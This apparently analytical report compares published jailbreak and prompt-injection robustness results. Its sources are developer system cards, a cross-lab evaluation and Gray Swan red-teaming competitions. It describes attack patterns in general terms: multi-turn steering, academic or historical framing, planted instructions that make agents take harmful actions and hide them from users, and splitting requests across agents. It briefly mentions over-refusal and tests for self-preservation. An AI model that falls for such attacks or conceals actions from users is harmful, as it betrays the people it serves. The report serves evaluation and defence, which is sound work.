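| Model and card | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June card | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Fable 5, September card | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1, September card | 94.67% | 99.53% |
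| Opus 5, September card | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5, September card | 96.67% | 99.20% |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest score here on the API and is nearly tied with Fable 5 for the highest on claude.ai. The API score may matter more to companies that build their own products on it, although the production classifiers would stop some of the failures.

The two rows for Fable 5 show why scores from different cards shouldn't be mixed. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are level in the September card, but comparing Fable 5's June score on claude.ai with Fable 5.1's September score would suggest that the failure rate had fallen by about two thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences between cards to routine updates of its evaluations. The set-up had also changed, since the June test on claude.ai included the classifiers and the fallback model and the September test did not.

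The classifiers seem to have made little difference to these scores in June. Mythos 5 scored 97.09% on the API without them, and Fable 5 scored 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. One would expect this if most of the requests were about topics such as self-harm or illegal drugs, which the cyber and biology classifiers are not designed to catch.

Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal substances. The model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic grades these answers strictly and counts many of them as failures, so the 94.67% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of serious harm.

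The longer conversations are closer to an attack, because Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who follows a written plan and gradually steers toward something harmful. On child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% of conversations without a system prompt and 100% of those on claude.ai. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that academic or historical framing could make it treat a harmful request as more legitimate. Jailbreakers commonly exploit both weaknesses. Anthropic also replaced its test of influence operations with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful, so scores in that area can't show whether the model improved.

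### Biology has no matching attack test

Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help with chemical and biological weapons, so much depends on Fable's biology classifiers. Yet in both cards the robustness section is in the cybersecurity chapter, and the biology chapter has no equivalent section. The biology evaluations mainly measure what the model can do.

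Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about biological weapons. The claude.ai system prompt raised its score, and Anthropic says the production safeguards also helped. These results give some evidence about the model's own refusals, but they don't measure how long a determined biologist would need to get past the classifiers.

It is also unclear which classifiers Fable 5.1 has. Anthropic says it deployed the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but it had loosened those in the August update, so "the same safeguards" could mean the June version or the August one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the loosened safeguards still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

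The classifiers matter more as the model improves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November card on a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult biology tasks. Of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk.

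### Prompt injection

Anthropic reported in its June system card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the same card's results for adaptive attacks on coding agents, which succeeded 0.41% of the time with Mythos 5 and 2.09% with Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the rate per attempt or the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked. If it is the rate per attempt, and attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios (1 − 0.9959^200) rather than 0.41%.

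### Most comparisons are with other Claude models

In the cyber robustness and harmful-request tests, Anthropic names only other Claude models as comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appears beside Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, but those scores measure skill at building exploits with safeguards off. One outside partner found Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it tested, but Anthropic names only Opus 4.7 and 4.8 among the others, so the finding can't support a ranking against other companies' models.

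Independent testing suggests that newer Claude models are harder to jailbreak. 0DIN, which keeps a catalog of jailbreaks, found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It expected the Fable 5 count to rise because the June suspension cut its testing short. The catalog contains only known jailbreaks, so the drop probably overstates how much harder it has become to invent a new jailbreak.

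## System cards from OpenAI, Google and the maker of Grok

OpenAI, like Anthropic, mostly compares its new models with its own older ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) uses GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as baselines. Robustness matters more for Astra than for either of those models because Astra is the first to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In lab tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and turned them into working attacks, with experts supervising but not helping.

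The card includes five tests of Astra's misuse safeguards, which differ in most of the variables from the first section.

| Test | Target | What the attacker could do or see | Effort | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity | Model alone | Nothing beyond prompts written in advance | Roughly 400 prompts per category | Unsafe help |
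| Multi-turn attackers | Model alone | React to the model's answers | Varied number of attempts | Unsafe help in any attempt |
| OpenAI's automated attacks on cybersecurity and biology | Model with safeguards | See the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | For cybersecurity, mainly exploits on a benchmark |
| Four private firms | Model with safeguards | See which stage blocked a request | Not stated | More forbidden help, graded by how much skill the model kept |
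| SecureBio's biology requests | Model with safeguards | Send plain requests, without a jailbreak | One benchmark | An answer instead of a refusal |

### Scores on attacks built for older models

OpenAI's most prominent jailbreak figures measure refusal training alone, with the production classifiers off. The company had attack models, including one called GPT-Red, write a fixed set of prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. It then recorded how often each model refused to give unsafe help. Later in September, it added scores for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. (The number of prompts in the table above is an estimate from the width of OpenAI's confidence intervals.)

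| Harm area | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

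The rise from 5.8% to 97.3% in biology probably overstates how much harder Astra is to jailbreak. As OpenAI acknowledges, the attack models wrote these prompts to beat the older models, which were therefore bound to do badly. On a more ordinary set of severe biology requests, which OpenAI drew from real use, red teaming and synthetic data, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%.

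Astra's scores are good evidence that attacks developed against older models mostly fail against it, but weaker evidence about how long an attacker would need to find new attacks that work. To compare that time across models, OpenAI would have to give the same attackers the same amount of time on each model and let them develop their attacks from scratch.

Half of the card's fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not have learned to refuse that attacker's prompts in particular. But the appendix table combines the results for both halves. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall. If all of those failures were on the unfamiliar attacker's prompts, its failure rate on those prompts would be 17%.

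The multi-turn test is better evidence because its attackers can respond to Astra's answers. These attackers also differed a lot from those OpenAI used in training. A model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n, so its failure rate is the attackers' success rate within n attempts. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts and reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

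Cybersecurity is Astra's weakest category in the table and also the area where OpenAI considers the model most capable of harm. An attacker who picked prompts at random from the cybersecurity set would get past Astra's refusals about once in 12 tries (1/0.085), but would still have to get past the classifiers. The same attacker would get past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals about once in two or three tries.

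Astra and GPT-5.6 may differ less as products than as models. When OpenAI repeated the 91.5% and 59% figures in a post about Astra's development, it said it had significantly strengthened the system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6 and then invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra. The test with fixed prompts measures those refusals but not the system-level safeguards, so it leaves out protection that GPT-5.6 already had.

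In the appendix, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol the most robust frontier models on its two jailbreak tests. All five models in the table are OpenAI's own, so the results don't show how they compare with Claude or Gemini. GPT-6 Luna also scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity, 87.5% to 79.8%. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's higher scores come from refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones, which a test with only harmful prompts can't detect.

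### Tests with the safeguards on

The full system checks conversations in two stages, much like the system around Claude Fable 5. For riskier uses, it can also pause an answer partway through while the second stage checks the answer.

OpenAI attacked this system with automated tools that could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which real attackers can see. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to a single A100 chip running for about 23 years, counting only the computing Astra needed to answer. This figure is very hard to compare with the hours of human work and numbers of attempts in Anthropic's cards, because the same computing time could cover many short attacks or a few long ones.

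In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the results depended on how new the attack was. OpenAI tried previously reported jailbreaks on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known Chrome bugs that Anthropic also uses. Neither these jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced any qualifying exploits. But searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them. It doesn't report how many jailbreaks it found or how widely they worked, so readers can't tell whether any were universal.

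Four private red-teaming firms attacked the system through a special API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI first checked whether each jailbreak unlocked more of what its policies forbid. For those that did, it measured how much skill the model lost, since some jailbreaks get a model to comply but leave it unable to do the work well. The firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria.

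ExploitBench suits the second step. Astra scores 100% on it without a jailbreak when the safeguards are off, so a lower score under a jailbreak would show how much the jailbreak had reduced its skill. However, OpenAI thinks the 100% may be inflated, because Astra has probably seen some of the benchmark's old bugs. In one case, it failed with the bug it was given, recalled a different one and used that to succeed. A jailbroken model could also rely on memory, which would make the jailbreak look more useful for new attacks than it is.

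OpenAI's account doesn't name the four firms or give the hours they worked. It also doesn't state how much forbidden help a jailbreak has to unlock, or how much skill the model has to keep, for the jailbreak to count. Without those thresholds, "none found" could mean that the firms got nothing useful or that they got several results just below the thresholds. The firms' result is also compatible with OpenAI's own successes, because the firms had access to less information than OpenAI's tools did, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the new jailbreaks before the firms tried.

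The fifth test, BioTIER, used no jailbreaks. This benchmark from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, mixes hazardous biology requests with harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

Astra refused only 82.9% of plain requests with every safeguard on, even though it had refused over 97% of jailbreak prompts about biology with the classifiers off. The likely reason is that SecureBio and OpenAI use different standards. SecureBio chose which requests to count as hazardous, and OpenAI's policy may permit some of them. SecureBio had also noted in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives instead of refusing vary a lot in risk, so the remaining 17.1% is not a rate of dangerous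 answers. The result does show that a model can do very well by its developer's standard and noticeably worse by an outside expert's.

All of these results are for standard access. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a level of access called Daybreak Blue, which raised the share of proof-of-concept exploits that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests. Two customers using the same model can therefore need very different amounts of effort to get the same exploit.

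The card also reports tests of prompt injection, which is hijacking a model through outside material. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 curated attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0%. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist than OpenAI's, because if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3% of the time.

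### A weakness that the classifiers hid

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra, and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He credits the company for reporting this plainly and considers the problem partly mitigated.

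A stricter boundary widens the safety margin, but that isn't quite the same as making the model more robust, because an attack that makes the model ignore the boundary altogether would work as well as before.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of several variants of the model with different safeguards. One variant had the biology classifiers off, another also lacked the model's own biology safeguards, and others had all safeguards on. In one of SecureBio's benchmarks, an agent tries to evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA.

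With the classifiers off, the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. This is somewhat safer than full compliance, but SecureBio points out that the user could apply the same methods to a harmful sequence.

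After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The update may be the adjustment to the refusal boundaries that Mowshowitz describes. In the variants with production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout.

If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have recorded 100% before and after the fix and missed the change. The change matters because an attacker might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers. In either case, the first variant would have had almost no other protection on this task. A score for the full system can't show whether it relies on one strong layer or several, which is a good argument for publishing results both with and without the classifiers.

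SecureBio received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. It had 15 working days, compared with the 20 in the European Union's code of practice, and only the last week with the versions closest to launch. It still found the problem within four days, early enough for OpenAI to change the model before release. The 100% is a refusal rate on plain requests, and SecureBio's benchmark doesn't measure how many of those refusals a determined attacker could get around.

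### How often developers report

Resistance to jailbreaks fell between two versions in the same model family, as the GPT-6.2 results show, so it also matters how often a developer publishes test results. According to Fortune, a Google spokesperson said in 2025 that the company would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. An AI governance expert worried that Google might then stop reporting separately on versions it had fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI similarly published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that year, saying it was not a frontier model.

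Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, refers readers to its safety reports for full evaluation results and mitigation plans, and to its model cards for summaries. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is one of the safety reports. The framework behind it covers four areas of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; research on machine learning; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

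Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out three months later, in February, and describes the model as the next in the Gemini 3 series and the company's most advanced for complex tasks at that time. If Google still publishes full results only once per model family, the closest detailed results are those for Gemini 3 Pro. They would apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro if the two models were equally robust, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 suggests that nobody should assume this without testing.

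xAI develops Grok, though FAR.AI lists the maker of the newer Grok 4.5 as SpaceXAI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) separates the model's behavior from its abilities. The behavior tests cover malicious use and loss of control, while the ability tests cover dual-use abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Only the malicious-use results are direct evidence about safeguards. A low score on an ability test would mean that an attacker gains little from a jailbreak, however easy the model is to jailbreak.

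xAI can deploy Grok 4.20 in two modes, one of which uses a single agent, and it advertises the model's ability to work as several agents. When several agents share a task, each may see only a part that looks harmless, as with the divided requests that Trajectory Labs used against Fable 5.1. A jailbreak result for one mode may therefore not hold for the other, so the description of the system version should include the mode.

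In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers' disclosures in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For biology and chemistry, it found Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations and both human and AI baselines. It rated Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and found no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1.

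These ratings are more than a year old and concern models that their developers have since replaced. They also cover tests of what a model can do, which developers often run with safeguards off to get the highest score. A company could do very well on this indicator and publish nothing about how hard its safeguards are to break. But the format would also work for robustness, because the institute recorded baselines and the number of tests, not only an overall grade.

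### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The same team ran the same attacks on models from both companies, which avoided one of the main problems with system cards. The method is still interesting, although the models are now obsolete.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared the results with those for four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so they would not interfere with the tests. The results therefore mainly reflect how each company had trained its models, and they provide little evidence of how hard the finished products were to jailbreak.

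The main jailbreak test used 60 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibit, each in about 20 variations, such as a translation or a version with distracting instructions. An automated grader gave every answer a badness score. OpenAI then averaged 1 minus the badness score over the worst 10% of attempts, a measure it calls Goodness@0.1. This makes sense for security because an attacker cares about the attempts that work rather than the average one.

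The two Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, and all four did much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from mistakes by the grader. These mistakes affected every model, but the Claude models more often. When asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against prospective tenants, for example, Sonnet 4 refused outright and Opus 4 redirected the landlord to lawful criteria, such as rental history. The grader counted only the refusal as a success.

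Measuring only the worst answers magnifies such mistakes. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly assigns the maximum badness to 5% of its answers. Those answers would make up half of the worst 10%, and the model would score about 0.5 instead of 1. An equally harmless model with only 1% of its answers misgraded this way would score 0.9. The first would look far less robust because of how it phrases its refusals. OpenAI found the difference only because people read the transcripts.

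Some real differences remained. The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about history, which o3 resisted better. o3 failed mostly on encoded requests, a few translations into less common languages, and combinations of several methods. The Claude models resisted some of the translated requests, but apparently because they weren't proficient enough in the language to answer, so this robustness would disappear as the models improved.

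In another test, the model had to act as a math tutor and guide a student without revealing the answer, while the student tried to persuade it in ordinary language to give the answer away. Sonnet 4 did better without reasoning than Opus 4 did with it, which surprised OpenAI because reasoning models had generally been more robust. Revealing the answer is harmless, so the test measures whether users can talk a model out of its instructions.

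The choice of attacks may also have favored the Claude models in OpenAI's 2025 test of conflicts between system prompts and users. OpenAI replayed conversations that its red teamers had developed against its own models, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this, because other models might have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The baselines for GPT-6 Astra have the same problem, but there it makes OpenAI's new model look better than its predecessors.

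According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic's half of the exchange tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse, among other things. Only the last of these is close to jailbreaking, and a model that readily helps with misuse may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI accepted that its models had room for improvement on misuse and said that GPT-5, released in the meantime, did significantly better. The two sets of results can't be combined into one ranking because the companies measured different things.

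Another reason OpenAI gave for avoiding sweeping conclusions was that each company knew its own models much better than the other's and had different access to them, and OpenAI had adapted its tests only minimally. An unfamiliar model might do badly because the test suits it poorly, or do well because the testers don't know its weaknesses. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and thought more standardized tools would make later rounds easier. It saw a particular role in this for independent evaluators such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

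## The Gray Swan red-teaming competitions

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each used the attacks its own staff knew best. Gray Swan, which also tested Fable 5.1 under contract, runs public competitions in which outsiders attack models from many developers on the same tasks. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's Zou (2025) explains that the company relies on people because, unlike a static benchmark, they adapt their attacks.

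Two of these competitions led to rankings of AI agents, one held in spring 2025 and one whose results came out in March 2026.

### How a competition works

Anyone can join the competitions. Participants choose a target behavior, such as getting a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records, and a model identified only by a code name. They write an attack, see the agent's response and soon learn whether the attempt counts as a break. The code names make it harder to concentrate on a famous company's model, though experienced participants may still recognize some models by their style.

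*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the judging in the first competition. Depending on the behavior, the competition judged what the agent had done with a program, a vote of three language models, or both. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to staff at AISI.

Some of the accepted breaks should not have counted. One task was to make an agent speak French against its instructions, and a participant passed by having it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. Participants won money for breaks, so they had a reason to look for gaps like this in the criteria. Appeals corrected only breaks that had been wrongly rejected, since participants don't appeal when their breaks are accepted.

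Gray Swan ranks each model by its number of breaks divided by its number of chats. Unlike most attack success rates in system cards, this rate is measured per chat rather than per goal, so it includes all failed attempts, even those by beginners.

### The 2025 agent challenge

Almost 2,000 people took part between March 8 and April 6, 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and 44 behaviors, and about 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others also contributed money. Participants broke every model on every behavior, so the ranking measures only how often attacks worked. Gray Swan (2025) published the full table, and a selection follows.

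| Rank | Model | Chats | Breaks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
| 4 | GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| 6 | o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| 8 | GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
| 15 | Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
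| 20 | Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| 22 | Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Participants needed about 68 chats per break on the top model and 15 on the bottom one. The ranking of the models in between is less certain. If every chat were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for o3's break rate would be about 2.2% to 2.8%, which includes the rates of every model from fourth place to eighth. The true uncertainty is larger because one person's chats tend to resemble each other.

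At their developers' request, seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous even after the challenge. None of the seven ranked higher than ninth.

The type of attack mattered more than the model. Zou and colleagues report average success rates of 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for instructions planted in material the agent reads. Their average over both types is 12.7%, but 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million chats is about 3.5%. The breakdown by attack type must use a different denominator or weighting, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

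### The agent-hijacking competition

The later competition covered only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios tested agents that call tools such as email, coding agents, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Gray Swan used four scenarios in a pilot and left them out of the per-model results.

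Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design. OpenAI, Meta, AISI and CAISI were also involved. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the center contributed to the analysis methods and received data for its own security tests.

Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, 4.8% on Kimi K2 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

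Dziemian and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the settings.

| Setting | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The same kind of calculation for single models gives intervals of roughly 0.4% to 0.6% for Opus 4.5 (12,000 attempts) and 8.1% to 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (19,600 attempts). These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and another 50 people might have tried different attacks.

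To count as a break, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. This criterion widened the gap between the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other requirements in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 met them in only 24% of such cases, which implies it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore 17 times as vulnerable by the official measure, but about eight times as vulnerable if only the action counts. Concealment matters because a user who learns of an attack can respond to it, but telling the user does little to undo some harms, such as deleted files.

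### What the participants could touch

Gray Swan wrote the system prompts and built the simulated tools. Participants supplied chat messages or the planted text. The set-up did not let them change the system prompt, write the start of the model's reply or fine-tune the model. (Dziemian and colleagues use "prefill" to mean the conversation that Gray Swan prepared before each attack, not the start of the model's reply.) The access tier closest to this set-up is the consumer app.

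Participants knew more than a real hijacker usually would. They could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the agent's user has asked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for single-attempt attacks. A hijacker who can try repeatedly, or in several stages, might do better.

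The hijacking competition tested models without their developers' production classifiers. Gray Swan asked for the classifiers to be removed where a vendor ran them by default, and it also turned reasoning off by default. The results therefore rank the models alone, and a deployed system with good classifiers could have placed much higher.

Zou and colleagues don't say whether any production classifiers were on during the 2025 challenge. Classifiers may have made little difference, since most of the behaviors were very different from what biology or cybersecurity classifiers detect. In one, a sales agent had to overcharge for insulin, and in another a hiring agent had to give an unqualified applicant a high score.

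The rankings also provide limited evidence about misuse, because the chosen behaviors mainly test whether an agent follows the rules of the business that deployed it and ignores instructions from strangers.

### How effort, prizes and scenarios change the order

The 2025 challenge paid $171,800 in prizes, including prizes for the most breaks, the fastest breaks and the first break of a particular model on a particular behavior. The main leaderboard counted unique breaks, and the top five participants tied at 924, which is 21 models times 44 behaviors. They had probably broken every combination that counted.

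A participant collecting unique breaks gets no credit for breaking the same weak model again, so they spend their remaining time on the harder ones. This may explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet received more chats than any other model. The additional failed attempts further lower the attack success rates against robust models. If Gray Swan had paid for every repeated success, participants would have had reason to reuse one working attack on the weakest models, and the success rates against those models would have risen.

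Gray Swan added o3 near the end of the competition, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. Participants had already spent weeks refining their attacks on other models, so o3 missed most of the early failed attempts.

A single participant can also have a large effect on the results. In the hijacking competition, one person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The number of breaks for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered attacks that worked so broadly. Both models might have ranked better if those participants had not taken part.

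A model's overall rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. Without the computer-use scenarios, it would still have come last, but by much less. Three other models couldn't process images and so weren't tested on computer use, which means their rates cover 29 scenarios instead of 37.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that uneven effort by attackers does not explain the order of the models, because the ranking stayed largely the same throughout the competition and the models with the highest rates had not attracted more attackers. This is convincing for a gap as wide as 0.5% to 8.5%, but much less so for models ranked next to each other. The team also advises against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

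### Attacks transfer mostly in one direction

After the hijacking competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two new ones. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on 25% to 64% of tries against other vulnerable models, but on 1% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0% against Opus 4.5. The 2025 challenge showed the same tendency, and models from the same developer also shared weaknesses in that challenge.

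Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a robust model requires exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for a weak one. A more ordinary reason may also be that someone who breaks the hardest model has often practiced on the easier ones, so the attack may already suit those models. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks.

One-way transfer broadly supports the rankings. Attacks that beat the top model usually beat the others too, so its lead probably isn't an accident of who took part. If the models had unrelated weaknesses, the order would depend heavily on the attackers, and a new group could reverse it. Transfer also exposes weaker models to attacks that other people developed against stronger ones, such as Opus.

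But it makes any ranking from a fixed set of attacks depend on where the attacks came from. Gray Swan's set included 344 attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, because so few attacks on Opus 4.5 had succeeded. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the whole set, beat Opus 4.5. Attacks on Claude models worked again at least half the time, so at least a third of those 67 were probably among the 44 that had already beaten it. A set made up mostly of attacks on weak models will make almost any strong model look nearly invulnerable.

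The ranking also changed lower down. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the competition, but in the rerun 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

### More capable models are only slightly more robust

Davies used data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan to test an earlier hope that smarter models would recognize attacks and stop falling for them. He compared the models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, which means that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models did somewhat better, but he attributes most of the recent progress to companies' investment in safeguards.

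Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA score and attack success rate. The square of this is about 0.096, so it may come from the same data as Davies's result, although Davies doesn't name his competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA but had very different attack success rates. In the 2025 challenge, GPT-4.5 did slightly worse than the much smaller GPT-4o.

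The correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, which includes both a strong benefit from capability and a small disadvantage. Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and one benchmark of science questions may miss the abilities that help an agent notice a planted instruction. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were consistently more robust, which could be due to capability or to differences in training.

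The hijacking data also can't show how much classifiers contribute, because Gray Swan had switched them off. Davies's point about investment relies more on AISI's own tests, in which one model took about ten minutes to break and another, released six months later, took over seven hours.

### How developers use the results

Gray Swan turns the successful attacks into benchmarks, and developers cite the benchmark scores more often than the original rankings. The first benchmark used 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, while the rate for some rivals reached 92%. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the 2025 benchmark because its models were at or near the best possible score.

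Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 used a newer benchmark from the hijacking competitions, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, repeated this comparison but left out the test conditions. Gray Swan had tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards, but tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had them. If so, the comparison put Opus 5 at a disadvantage.

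Two months later, the result for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. The benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and this time Anthropic's blocking classifiers were on. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose too, from 20.0% in Anthropic's July card to 27.0% in OpenAI's September card, which used 1,810 attacks. Citations of scores from this benchmark should therefore include the edition.

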